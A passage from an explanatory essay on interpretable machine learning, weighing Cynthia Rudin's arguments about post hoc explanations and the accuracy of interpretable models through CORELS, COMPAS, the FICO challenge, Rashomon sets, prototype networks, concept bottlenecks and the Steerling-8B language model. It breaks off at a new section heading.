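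A summary can also be an explanation. Bordt and colleagues write that not every way of condensing a function has explanatory value, which implies that some do. The separate lines for carriers and non-carriers in the hospital example are statistics, but they also explain quite well how the model treats the dose. Calling every result a summary would hide the difference between those that explain and those that don't, just as calling every result an explanation does now. It would be more useful to state which question each result answers, as Bordt and colleagues recommend.

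### Whether usage has changed

Rudin's papers have only partly adopted the proposal. In their 2019 manuscript, Rudin and Shaposhnik say they have replaced the misleading term "explanation" with "summary-explanation", which still contains the old word. The journal version, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), puts "explanations" in quotation marks when it refers to other local models. But its abstract says the method can "explain" any predictive model, where the manuscript's abstract said "interpret". *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, lists summary-explanations as one of "three types of explanations".

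In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues include "other statistics" among the tools for explaining black boxes and call the term "explainable artificial intelligence" misleading, but they still write about "posthoc explanations". In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin still uses "Explainability" to mean explaining black boxes.

Some other researchers adopted the term "summary-explanation". *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) builds on Rudin and Shaposhnik's method and gives a summary-explanation that covers 594 people in the FICO data.

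Software names have helped keep the old vocabulary in use. LIME and SHAP both have "explanations" in their full names. Captum, a PyTorch library that Oh cites, was introduced by its developers in 2020 as a "model interpretability library", although it works on networks that are already trained. That wording blurs Rudin's distinction between interpretable models and post hoc explanations of black boxes.

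Research since 2024 has mostly kept the term "explanation" while accepting much of Rudin's criticism. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes explanations as "approximations of what a system outputs", which is close to Rudin's view, but still calls them explanations. Even Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post hoc explanations, call them "mere approximations" of a black box's reasoning when setting out the case against them. Bordt and colleagues suspect that the word encourages people to expect something like a human explanation, but they use it throughout.

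Rudin's other distinction, between explaining a black box and building an interpretable model, has had more success. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) adopts it and credits her. Its use is far from universal, however. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) explains the difference between interpretability and explainability but says it will use the two terms "loosely and interchangeably", as is common in the literature.

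## Whether an interpretable model can be as accurate

Instead of explaining a black box, Rudin would replace it with a model that people can read. If that model were much less accurate, a hospital would have good reason to keep the black box and accept imperfect explanations. Her advice therefore depends on how much accuracy people lose by switching.

### What Rudin claims

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She makes this claim mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of missed payments. Once analysts have prepared such data properly, she writes, complex models such as neural networks and boosted trees (long sums of small decision trees) often do not perform significantly better than simple ones such as logistic regression and rule lists. She accepts that deep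 learning has a large advantage on images, and she makes a more cautious claim there.

The best rule list can't fit the training data better than the best model of any kind, because rule lists are among the models available. But people want predictions for new cases, and a more flexible model can lose its advantage there because some of the patterns it learned were coincidences in the training data.

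A single example is enough to refute the claim that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate than black boxes. But a hospital deciding whether to give up its black box needs to know how much accuracy, if any, it would lose on its own data.

Rudin cites a 2016 chart from DARPA, an American defence research agency, as an example of blind belief in the myth. DARPA published it when inviting research on explainable AI. The chart shows a smooth trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but its axes have no units and it isn't based on any data.

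Rudin also argues that being able to read a model can raise accuracy. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using dispatchers' typed notes and cable records dating back to the nineteenth century. The results of different algorithms run on the same version of the data differed by at most 1%. In her 2025 essay on the statistician Leo Breiman, she recalls that boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data. According to Rudin, fixing these faults improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

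That is a good reason to use readable models during development, but it is weaker evidence for using one as the final model, because a team could train a black box on the repaired data. Post hoc explanations can also reveal some faults. Rudin describes a network that read the word "portable" on X-rays, and writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem.

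### How CORELS chooses its rules

The strongest single example for Rudin's claim is the rule list for predicting arrests described in the first section. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, explain how CORELS finds such lists. It minimises the general objective given in the first section, which for a rule list becomes

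$$R(d)=\ell(d)+\lambda K$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the share of training cases that the list $d$ gets wrong, $K$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, a list of three rules that misclassifies 33% of the cases scores 0.36.

Older algorithms add one rule or split at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that moment, and may miss a better combination. CORELS searches for the best list overall. There are too many lists to try them all (100 possible conditions already give about nine billion ordered lists of five), so it eliminates many at once. It can do this because each case gets its prediction from the first rule that fits, so adding rules at the bottom can't undo mistakes made at the top. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.36, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35% of the cases. Every list that begins with those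 two rules must score at least 0.37, so CORELS can discard them all without checking them.

When no candidates are left, CORELS has proved that its list has the lowest possible score on the training data. Rudin reports that this took less than a minute for the records from Broward County. The proof covers only rule lists built from the conditions supplied to the algorithm, so it does not rule out a better model of another kind. The result was:

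| Order | Condition | Prediction within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male and aged 18 to 20 | Arrest |
| 2 | Aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences | Arrest |
| 3 | More than three earlier offences | Arrest |
| 4 | Everyone else | No arrest |

### The comparison with COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues report that, on defendants left out of the training data, the CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. The difference is too small to matter. Neither model is very good, since predicting no arrest for everybody would have been right about 55% of the time. Rudin adds that the two models have similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

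Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching its accuracy does not show that a rule list can match the best machine learning models. But Angelino and colleagues also compared their lists with random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, and found the same accuracy. They got the same result on records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether officers would find a weapon.

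Other simple models have done about as well on the Florida data, including one that used only age and the number of earlier convictions. Hany Farid, who worked on that comparison, told The Verge that he had expected more data and a more complex model to improve accuracy, but found that they didn't. Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, replied that the small sample had led the researchers to overfit. That seems unlikely for a model with two inputs, which has little capacity to fit noise. Equivant's official response also objected that the researchers had no independent sample for validation. This objection is stronger, because data from one Florida county can't show how either model would do elsewhere.

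Equal accuracy also doesn't make the rule list suitable for a court. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models can't be used to make policy, because the models are not causal and ignore the different harms of a missed arrest and a false alarm. In their reply to the company, Rudin and colleagues print a version of the list with slightly different age bands and say they are not recommending it. They use it to show that being able to see what a model computes lets people criticise it.

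Two equally accurate models can also classify individuals very differently. If each is right about 66% of defendants, they could in principle disagree about as many as 68% of them, with each model right in half of those cases. Replacing COMPAS with a rule list might leave the number of mistakes unchanged but shift them to different people.

### Mistakes in the answers

An accuracy figure from a research dataset assumes that the inputs are as good in practice as they were in the study. Rudin thinks this favours short models, because staff have fewer answers to enter. She puts the number of factors in COMPAS at more than 130 and supposes that people make typing errors in 1% of them. If the errors are independent, the share of forms with at least one is

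$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$$

This is consistent with her statement that more than half of the forms would contain an error. In their paper on COMPAS, Rudin and colleagues overstated the effect by suggesting that a 1% error rate could put several errors on almost everybody's form. Only about 37% of forms would have two or more.

As described earlier, the company says that most of the 137 answers do not enter the risk score, and Rudin and colleagues accept a maximum of 26 for the violence score. The published version of their COMPAS paper says "up to 137 variables" where the earlier manuscript said 137. The Verge quotes the company as saying that the risk assessment "has six inputs only". The figures of six and 26 may be compatible, because each subscale in the company's formula summarises several answers and may count as a single input. The choice of figure makes a large difference to Rudin's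 argument:

| Answers that affect the score | Forms with at least one error, at a rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| 130 | 73% |
| 26 | 23% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 3, as in the rule list | 3% |

With 26 answers, errors would still be far more common than with the rule list, but most forms would be correct. Rudin uses the 1% rate only as an illustration.

These figures are counts of errors, many of which won't change a decision. In a score that adds up 26 answers, one wrong answer may barely change the total. But in the rule list, typing 2 instead of 4 for a 40-year-old's earlier offences changes the prediction from arrest to no arrest. Rudin and colleagues describe a case in California where the scoring system was very simple, but somebody entered a defendant's criminal history as much shorter than it was. The defendant was released and killed a bystander before his trial.

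A readable model makes it easier to find an error and prove that it mattered. Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole and only afterwards noticed an error on his COMPAS form. He could not get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. With the rule list, he could have worked out the predictions with and without the error himself.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, together with Google and several universities, ran a competition on explainable machine learning. Entrants received credit records with 23 features and had to build a black box that predicted who would default on a loan, then explain it. Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, built an interpretable model instead. Because the features already had clear meanings, the team expected most algorithms to perform almost equally well.

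Their two-layer additive risk model sorts the features into groups, such as those about late payments. A small model turns each group into a score, and another small model combines the scores. It won the competition's FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compare it with other models on ten test sets:

| Model | Correct predictions | AUC |
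|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine (best version) | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who defaulted than to a random person who did not. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so the order of the models means little. A decision tree with only seven leaves and an additive model with 11 features were each about 72% accurate.

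Rudin has warned that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than the methods they compare them with. This comparison is open to the same suspicion, since she and her colleagues ran it and favour interpretable models. Still, plain logistic regression, which is not a new algorithm, did as well as any other method.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had described a similar result in 2001. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights, and models with 27 to 36 features did equally well. He was commenting on an article by Breiman, who had argued that accuracy usually requires complex models. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception, but Rudin says in her 2025 essay that it is the norm.

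Rudin and colleagues think the FICO result makes it more likely that accurate, interpretable models exist for other data, because the organisers had assumed that none existed for theirs. This goes too far. All the methods levelled off at about 73% accuracy, so there may have been little more to gain from a complex model. FICO's staff had also already turned raw credit histories into 23 meaningful features. Where a table's columns are less helpful, a neural network may be needed to construct such features.

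### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin argues that for most datasets, many models fit about equally well, so some of them are probably interpretable. Breiman called the existence of many good models the Rashomon effect, after the film *Rashomon*, in which four people give different accounts of the same murder.

The Rashomon set contains every model in a given class whose error is within a small margin of the best. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, $\mathcal F$ is the class and $\theta$ is the margin, the set is

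$$\{f\in\mathcal F:\ L(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal F}L(g)+\theta\}$$

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set. If a class contains 1,000 models and 120 of them come within one percentage point of the best, the ratio is 12%.

The models in the set can rely on different features. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much the error rose. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the error of boosted trees by 18% and that of the additive model by 1%. Scrambling the use of revolving credit raised the error of logistic regression by 23% and left the additive model unaffected. An applicant could therefore get a different true reason for a refusal depending on which of several equally good models the lender chose.

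Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr turned the idea into a theorem in 2022 about a class of complex models and a smaller class of simple ones. Its main assumption is that every complex model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$, where distance measures how much two models' predictions differ.

As an analogy, suppose every point in a country is within one kilometre of a post office. If four separate circles with a radius of one kilometre fit inside a county, the county must contain at least four post offices, one in each circle. The points are complex models, the post offices are simple models and the county is the Rashomon set. The more separate circles of radius $\delta$ fit inside the set, the more simple models it must contain.

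The theorem applies only if the set of good models has room for circles as well as a large area. A county 100 kilometres long and 50 metres wide has an area of five square kilometres, but no such circle fits inside it, so it may have no post office. A set can also look large only because it contains the same model many times. For example, reordering the hidden units of a neural network changes its list of weights but not its predictions. Rudin allows for this by requiring the good models to have diverse predictions.

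The assumption about distance is harder to justify. Rudin and colleagues call it reasonable because shallow decision trees can approximate deeper ones, but the approximation gets worse as the trees get shorter. If "simple" means a tree of depth ten, which can have 1,024 leaves, a close match may always exist, but no judge could read the tree. If "simple" means a tree with seven leaves, $\delta$ may be so large that no circle fits in the set.

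A large Rashomon set can lack an interpretable member. Suppose ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 equally common types of person, and a coin toss has decided for each type whether 90% or 10% of its members default. The best possible model predicts the more common outcome for every type and is right 90% of the time. Predicting the less common outcome for one type lowers accuracy by less than 0.08 percentage points, so a model can do this for 12 types and stay within one percentage point of the best. More than $10^{27}$ models are this accurate, but almost certainly none of them is a short decision tree or rule list.

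Real data are rarely this difficult. Risk of arrest mostly falls with age and rises with the number of earlier offences, and a short model can describe such patterns well. But the short model works because arrests follow these patterns, and a large set of accurate models doesn't guarantee that such patterns exist. Rudin was careful in 2019 to write that a large set "probably" contains interpretable models.

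### Why noise helps

In a second paper, from 2023, Semenova and colleagues argued that noise is one reason so many datasets have large Rashomon sets. An outcome is noisy if people with identical features can have different outcomes. If 100 defendants have identical records and 40 of them are arrested again, every model that predicts yes or no from those records is wrong about at least 40 of them, however complex it is.

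Rudin and colleagues describe the argument as a path with four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error less certain. On 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for a model that is right 66% of the time, and 0.3 points for one that is right 99% of the time.
2. Models that look good on the training data then do worse on new data, because they have partly fitted the noise.
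3. The analyst notices this in testing and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models comes close to the best, so the Rashomon ratio is higher, and by the argument about circles even simpler models may do as well.

The third step leaves open how simple the new class is. An analyst who cuts a boosted model from 500 trees to 50 has simplified it, but still can't read it.

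The path also depends on the amount of data. The outcomes in the coin-toss example are noisy, and no method could learn the table from 500 records, because most types of person would not appear in them. A million records would include nearly a thousand people of each type, and a flexible model could learn almost all of the table. A short rule list would then be much less accurate than the flexible model, although the noise would be the same.

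Rudin's 2025 essay emphasises noise more than her 2019 article did. It contrasts noisy problems, such as predicting crime or ozone levels, with problems such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the picture determines the label. She thinks complex neural networks dominate the second kind but can't make much difference to the first. She concludes that the trade-off "does not exist in the presence of noisy outcomes". Earlier in the essay, she says this requires enough noise and simple models that can represent the complex ones well enough. The coin-toss example doesn't meet the second condition.

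How noisy a prediction problem is also depends on which features people record. Two defendants with the same age and criminal history may differ in ways that a longer file would show, and a model given that file might predict their outcomes better. Simple and complex models that are equally accurate on the features an agency collects today may not be equally accurate after it adds new ones.

The essay also uses a broader definition of a simple model. According to Rudin, Breiman was thinking of linear models and of trees grown by CART, his 1984 algorithm, which splits the data step by step without searching for the best overall tree. She includes additive models, in which risk can fall with age and then level off, and trees that modern algorithms optimise. Both can fit on a sheet of paper. So Breiman may have been right that the simple models available to him were less accurate, and Rudin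 may be right that current ones can be as accurate as black boxes.

Because outcomes are noisy, a short tree can also predict as well as a black box even when it is a poor surrogate for it. A surrogate has to imitate a fixed formula that contains no noise, so every simplification risks a mismatch, whereas training a model on real, noisy outcomes allows many good solutions. Rudin and colleagues accept that explaining an already chosen model generally involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

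### Tests on many datasets

Most of the evidence so far comes from Rudin and her collaborators, and from data about crime and credit. Broader comparisons partly support her. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability, though a black box could still be more accurate on some of the datasets.

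Rudin and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark for which McElfresh and colleagues assembled a special collection of hard datasets. Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that algorithms seldom differ much on ordinary tabular datasets. But the collection also shows that the choice of algorithm matters for some datasets, and a lender can't tell whether its own data are among them without testing.

Newer black boxes may have widened the gap. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. They reported that it clearly outperformed earlier methods, including tuned boosted trees, on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. This is evidence against the view that all good methods perform about the same on tabular data. It doesn't show how much accuracy a court or a lender would lose by using an interpretable model, because the result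 is an average over many datasets, some of them much less noisy than data on arrests or defaults. But a comparison from 2018 is no longer enough to show that an interpretable model matches the best black box.

In 2022, Andrew Bell and colleagues questioned whether interpretable models are easier to understand than black boxes. They measured the accuracy of both kinds of model in two public policy settings and tested how well people understood them, for instance by asking people to predict a model's output or name its most important feature. Like Rudin, they found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. However, people understood the black boxes as well as the supposedly interpretable models, and more information about a model sometimes seemed to confuse them.

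This weakens the assumption that a model is understandable because it is a short tree or a linear formula, but it matters less to someone checking a particular decision. A defendant may be bad at guessing what a rule list would predict for other people, but she can still apply its four lines to her own case, or ask a lawyer to.

### The cost in expert time

Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take considerable effort to build. Constraints such as a limit on the number of rules make the computation harder, and an expert in the field has to decide what counts as readable and which features make sense. Many organisations lack analysts with the right training. One of her medical collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand, adding and dropping variables and rounding the points, before an algorithm helped him finish it.

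The computing has since become much easier. Rudin and colleagues report that their algorithms found the seven-leaf tree for the FICO data in 8.1 seconds and the additive model with 11 features in 3.15 seconds. Other programs can list every good tree of a limited size, usually in minutes. For the COMPAS data, one such list contains 1,365 trees. A judge or doctor can search such a list for a tree that agrees with what she knows about the field.

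Choosing among 1,365 trees still takes an expert's time. Rudin and colleagues write that users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model, because they can see its flaws. They recommend measuring what a black box can achieve, trying to match it with modern interpretable methods, and then letting the user look through the alternatives. A team that follows this advice builds both kinds of model, so it learns how much accuracy it loses on its own data by using the interpretable one.

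Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. This is convincing for a state court system, which can spread the work over thousands of defendants, but less so for a small clinic that has no analyst and can buy a well-tested black box. The clinic has to compare the black box with the model its own staff could build and maintain, which may be much worse than one built by Rudin's laboratory.

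## Interpretable neural networks and language models

The readable models described so far started from tables whose columns already had a clear meaning. A photograph is a grid of pixel values, and no short rule about single pixels can tell two species of sparrow apart, so part of the model has to learn useful features first. Rudin's group let a network learn the features and made the final step readable.

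### How a prototype network classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of its training images. Rudin was one of the team. In an example that Rudin and colleagues give, the network labels a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like the head and wing bars of known clay-colored sparrows. It works as follows:

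1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, $z$, that encodes one patch of the image.
2. The model stores several prototypes for each species. A prototype, $p$, is a list of numbers of the same length.
3. The model measures the distance between every cell and every prototype, and converts it into a similarity score.
4. For each prototype, the model keeps the highest score found anywhere in the image. The scores for all the cells form a heatmap that shows where the prototype matched.
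5. A weighted sum of these highest scores gives a total for each species, and the species with the highest total wins.

The similarity score is

$$s(z,p)=\log\left(\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert+\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a distance of 0.1 scores 2.4 and a distance of 1 scores 0.7.

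In the last step of learning the prototypes, the model replaces each one with the nearest encoded patch from a training image of the same species, so a user can look at the patch. Without this step, a prototype would be a list of numbers with no corresponding picture.

Suppose a bird's head and wing bars score 3.0 and 2.0 against the clay-colored sparrow's prototypes, and 1.5 and 2.5 against the chipping sparrow's. If every weight is 1, the totals are 5.0 and 4.0, and the network picks the clay-colored sparrow because of the head scores. The network uses these totals to make its prediction, so the explanation can't attribute the prediction to a prototype that the network didn't use, whereas a surrogate model's explanation might.

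Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species and reported losing at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the networks they built it from. The true loss may be somewhat larger, because *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that the original code let accuracy on the test images influence training. It also reports that the code for ProtoPNet's successors did not use a separate validation set either. The comparison also depends on how well the ordinary networks are trained, which is why *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) retrained them instead of relying on the published figures. A loss of 3.5 points would matter more in reading cancer scans than in identifying birds, since it would mean 35 more errors per 1,000 scans.

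### Patches that only the network finds similar

The explanation "this looks like that" assumes that the network's measure of similarity matches what its users see as similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in both directions with ProtoPNets built on three different networks.

They started with photographs in which a head prototype had correctly matched the bird's head. They then searched for a change to the pixels, of at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, that would lower the score at the head and raise it somewhere else. In one case the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the head. People can't see the change, and the network still classified every altered image correctly, so a test of accuracy would not reveal the problem.

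In the second experiment, which needed no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs. This could easily happen if the photographs came from different sources. A compressed test image strongly matched the trained network's prototypes, but the scores fell sharply for the original version of the same photograph, which looks almost identical to a person. The network had learned to use compression traces to recognise species, but its explanations showed only two similar patches of bird.

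This resembles the hospital tags that saliency maps failed to reveal reliably, but here the model was supposed to be interpretable. The experiments show that such failures can happen but do not measure how common they are in ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their work as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They found that training on altered images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy. They worry most about medical images, where a doctor may not notice an absurd match as easily as anyone would notice a head matched to a stomach.

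Another problem is that ProtoPNet's heatmaps can highlight the wrong part of a photograph. To draw a heatmap, ProtoPNet stretches the grid of scores over the photograph, as if each cell described only the square beneath it. In a deep network, a cell can also depend on pixels far outside that square, so the highlighted patch may not contain what produced the score. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* tests this by starting with a random image and restoring the real pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them. If the heatmap is right, the first few pixels should matter most. The paper concludes that only its own method truly locates parts of the object. That method uses shallower networks but still had higher accuracy than ProtoPNet. This conclusion comes from the developers of a rival model, but the problem they identify follows from how deep networks are built.

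Rudin's group has tried to control where prototypes respond. In 2021 Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues adapted the method to lesions in breast scans. Radiologists marked the relevant area in some of the training images, and training penalised prototypes that responded elsewhere. This discourages a model from using a label at the edge of a scan. But a prototype could still match the right area for the wrong reason, such as compression, which affects the lesion as well as the background.

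*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* fits prototypes to a network after it has been trained. Its explanations are therefore post hoc, but they have the same form as ProtoPNet's, so a user can't tell from the form of an explanation whether the model behind it is interpretable.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses named concepts instead of example patches. One part of the network estimates the concepts from the input, and a second part, usually a weighted sum, predicts the outcome from the concepts alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the outcome the severity of arthritis. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as the outcome. A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly detected bone spurs can correct that estimate and get a new prediction.

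The weakness of these models is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about something other than that concept. Suppose the network gives bone spurs a score of 0.90 in X-rays from one hospital and 0.91 in X-rays from another hospital with sicker patients. A final layer that gives this score a weight of 100 turns the difference of 0.01 into a whole point of severity. The score still detects bone spurs very well, but it also encodes which hospital the patient attended, and the explanation leaves this out.

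Training encourages concept scores to carry extra information, because it helps to predict the outcome. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Someone who changes the score can correctly predict the effect on the output, so the explanation describes the calculation correctly. It is still misleading, because part of the effect comes from gender.

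Koh and colleagues dealt with leakage by training the two parts separately and giving the second part the true concept labels, so it never learns to exploit small differences in the scores. This works well only if the listed concepts are enough to predict the outcome. When they aren't, designers can loosen the bottleneck or add a channel for features that nobody has named. Both changes can recover accuracy, but they let through the kind of information that the bottleneck was meant to exclude.

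### Below the readable layer

In prototype networks and concept bottlenecks, only one part of the model is constrained to be interpretable, and the rest is an ordinary black box. In a decision tree, by contrast, the constraint applies to the whole model. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues see the same limitation in most neural networks that researchers call interpretable.

They give two further examples. The first is attention weights, which people read as the importance of each word. The layers below have already mixed the words together, so a high weight on "good" may reflect the "not" before it. The second is modular networks, which answer a question by assembling a short program, such as "find the numbers, filter them and take the largest". Anyone can read the program, but each instruction is a separate neural network that may not do what its name suggests.

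Most ordinary image classifiers also end in a weighted sum, so a readable last layer isn't much of an achievement in itself. A designer could define a single concept called "malignant", have a deep network compute it and let the last layer copy the answer. Every prediction would then have an exact explanation that was useless to the doctor. How much a readable layer explains depends on how much of the computation is left for it to do.

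ProtoPNet does far better than this, because it gives a radiologist a particular place and a particular comparison, both of which she can dispute. But its claim that one patch "looks like" another depends on how the network encoded them, and nobody can read that encoding. Rudin complained that a saliency map marks a region without showing what the network does with it. A prototype has a milder form of the same fault, since it does not show whether colour, shape or image compression made the two patches similar.

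### Why language models have no short equivalent

A language model takes a passage of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next or fill a gap. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ possible sequences of three, and the right continuation may depend on a name from many pages earlier. The model also has to store millions of facts, such as the one needed to complete "The capital of Mongolia is". A list of rules that did all this would be far too long for anyone to read, even if each rule were simple.

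Rudin's argument about noise applies poorly to language models. The next word is often uncertain, but larger models trained on more text have kept getting better at predicting it. Simple models can match complex ones on arrest data, but nobody has found a short, readable model that predicts text nearly as well as a large one. Designers instead try to make particular parts of a large model readable.

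Some of these attempts adapt ideas used for images. According to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2025) built concepts for narrow tasks, such as sorting news into world affairs, sport, business and technology. Backpack language models (2023) give each token several "sense" vectors that people can inspect. PRISM (2026) forms each prediction from a mixture of prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues consider the concepts for narrow tasks too limited for a general model, and describe Backpack models and PRISM as much smaller in scale than their own model.

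### A language model with a concept layer

In August 2026, a team at Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Julius Adebayo, who led the tests of saliency maps on scrambled networks, supervised the project. The model writes by filling in blocks of 64 masked tokens, whereas most language models write one token at a time. Guide Labs also offers it through its own product.

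Between the main network and the output layer sits a concept module. It rewrites the network's internal state $h$ as a sum of three parts:

$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

The first part covers more than 33,000 named concepts. In it, $k_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ and $K_i$ is the concept's direction in the model's internal space. The second part covers about three times as many features, which the model learned without labels. The last part, $\varepsilon$, is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each concept adds an exact amount to the score of every possible token. The finished model uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed features at a time, so that a person can read the list.

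This exactness is a weak guarantee. Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, the three parts would add up to $h$ even if the concept strengths were random. Local accuracy in SHAP has the same limitation. Guide Labs recognises the risk that the model could rely mostly on the remainder, so it randomly drops some of the remainder during training, which pushes the model to use the concepts.

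The company reports that named concepts and unnamed features together account for 89% of the output in the final version. That figure doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute on their own. Suppose the word "goal" scores 6.0, with 3.0 from named concepts such as football, 2.4 from unnamed features and 0.6 from the remainder. Named concepts and unnamed features would together account for 90% of the score, but named concepts would account for only half. Anyone who wants to know what an unnamed feature means has to work it out after training, which is post hoc explanation.

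The concept names need checking too. People could not label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs had one language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into concepts and trained a second model to label the rest. In a blind test, people rated how well different names fitted the characteristic words of a concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of closely related concepts. This is good evidence that the names make sense to people, but it does not establish that the trained model uses each concept as its name suggests.

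Leakage is also possible. To guard against it, Guide Labs often replaced the model's concept strengths with the true labels early in training, much as Koh and colleagues had done. It then phased this out, because no labels are available when people use the model. None of its four measures of interpretability directly tests how much extra information the concepts carry. One of them, the error in detecting concepts, is only 0.002, but a low error is easy to achieve because nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a typical passage contained ten concepts, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.003.

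### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size. The table gives average scores in percent, first for the base models on seven benchmarks and then for the versions trained to follow instructions on six.

| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
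| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version scores about 11% below the average of the others, which Guide Labs calls competitive because those models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation. The instruction version, which is closer to what people would use, scores 26% below the average. The gap could come from the smaller training budget, the unusual way of generating text or the concept layer, but this table doesn't show how much each contributes.

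Guide Labs made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module. It concludes that the module reduces performance by the same small amount at every model size. But the module made up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The company acknowledges that this handicaps the smallest models and so exaggerates how quickly models with the module improve as they get larger. Its formula also slightly underestimated the full-size model's prediction error, giving 2.61 when the actual figure was 2.72.

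Another of its experiments found a trade-off between interpretability and performance. Removing the remainder $\varepsilon$ forced every prediction through the concept module, but the model performed so much worse that Guide Labs kept the remainder. This suggests that Rudin's results for credit scores and arrests don't transfer to language. It doesn't refute her, because she denied only that a trade-off is necessary and mostly had tabular data in mind.

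The team also tested whether adding a concept's direction to the internal state makes the model write about that concept. After the first stage of training, this failed for about a third of the less common concepts at every strength they tried. Training the model specifically to respond to the added directions raised a combined score for relevance and fluency from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 with the earlier version. So a direction can be named and used in the model's calculation without giving people reliable control over what the model writes.

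Guide Labs claims less than the phrase "inherently interpretable" suggests, and it says it does not claim that people can understand the entire model. Its method for tracing an output to training texts measures only similarity, so it can't show that a text caused the output. To find which words in the prompt mattered, it uses integrated gradients, a post hoc method covered by the theorems on attribution discussed earlier. It improves the method by using a mask token as the baseline, because the model learned to treat that token as missing information. But the method also runs the model on blends of the mask and the real word, which did not occur in training.

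All the figures for Steerling-8B come from its developer. An outside researcher could test the model by planting a known shortcut in the training data, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags, and checking whether the named concepts reveal the shortcut.

### Sparse weights

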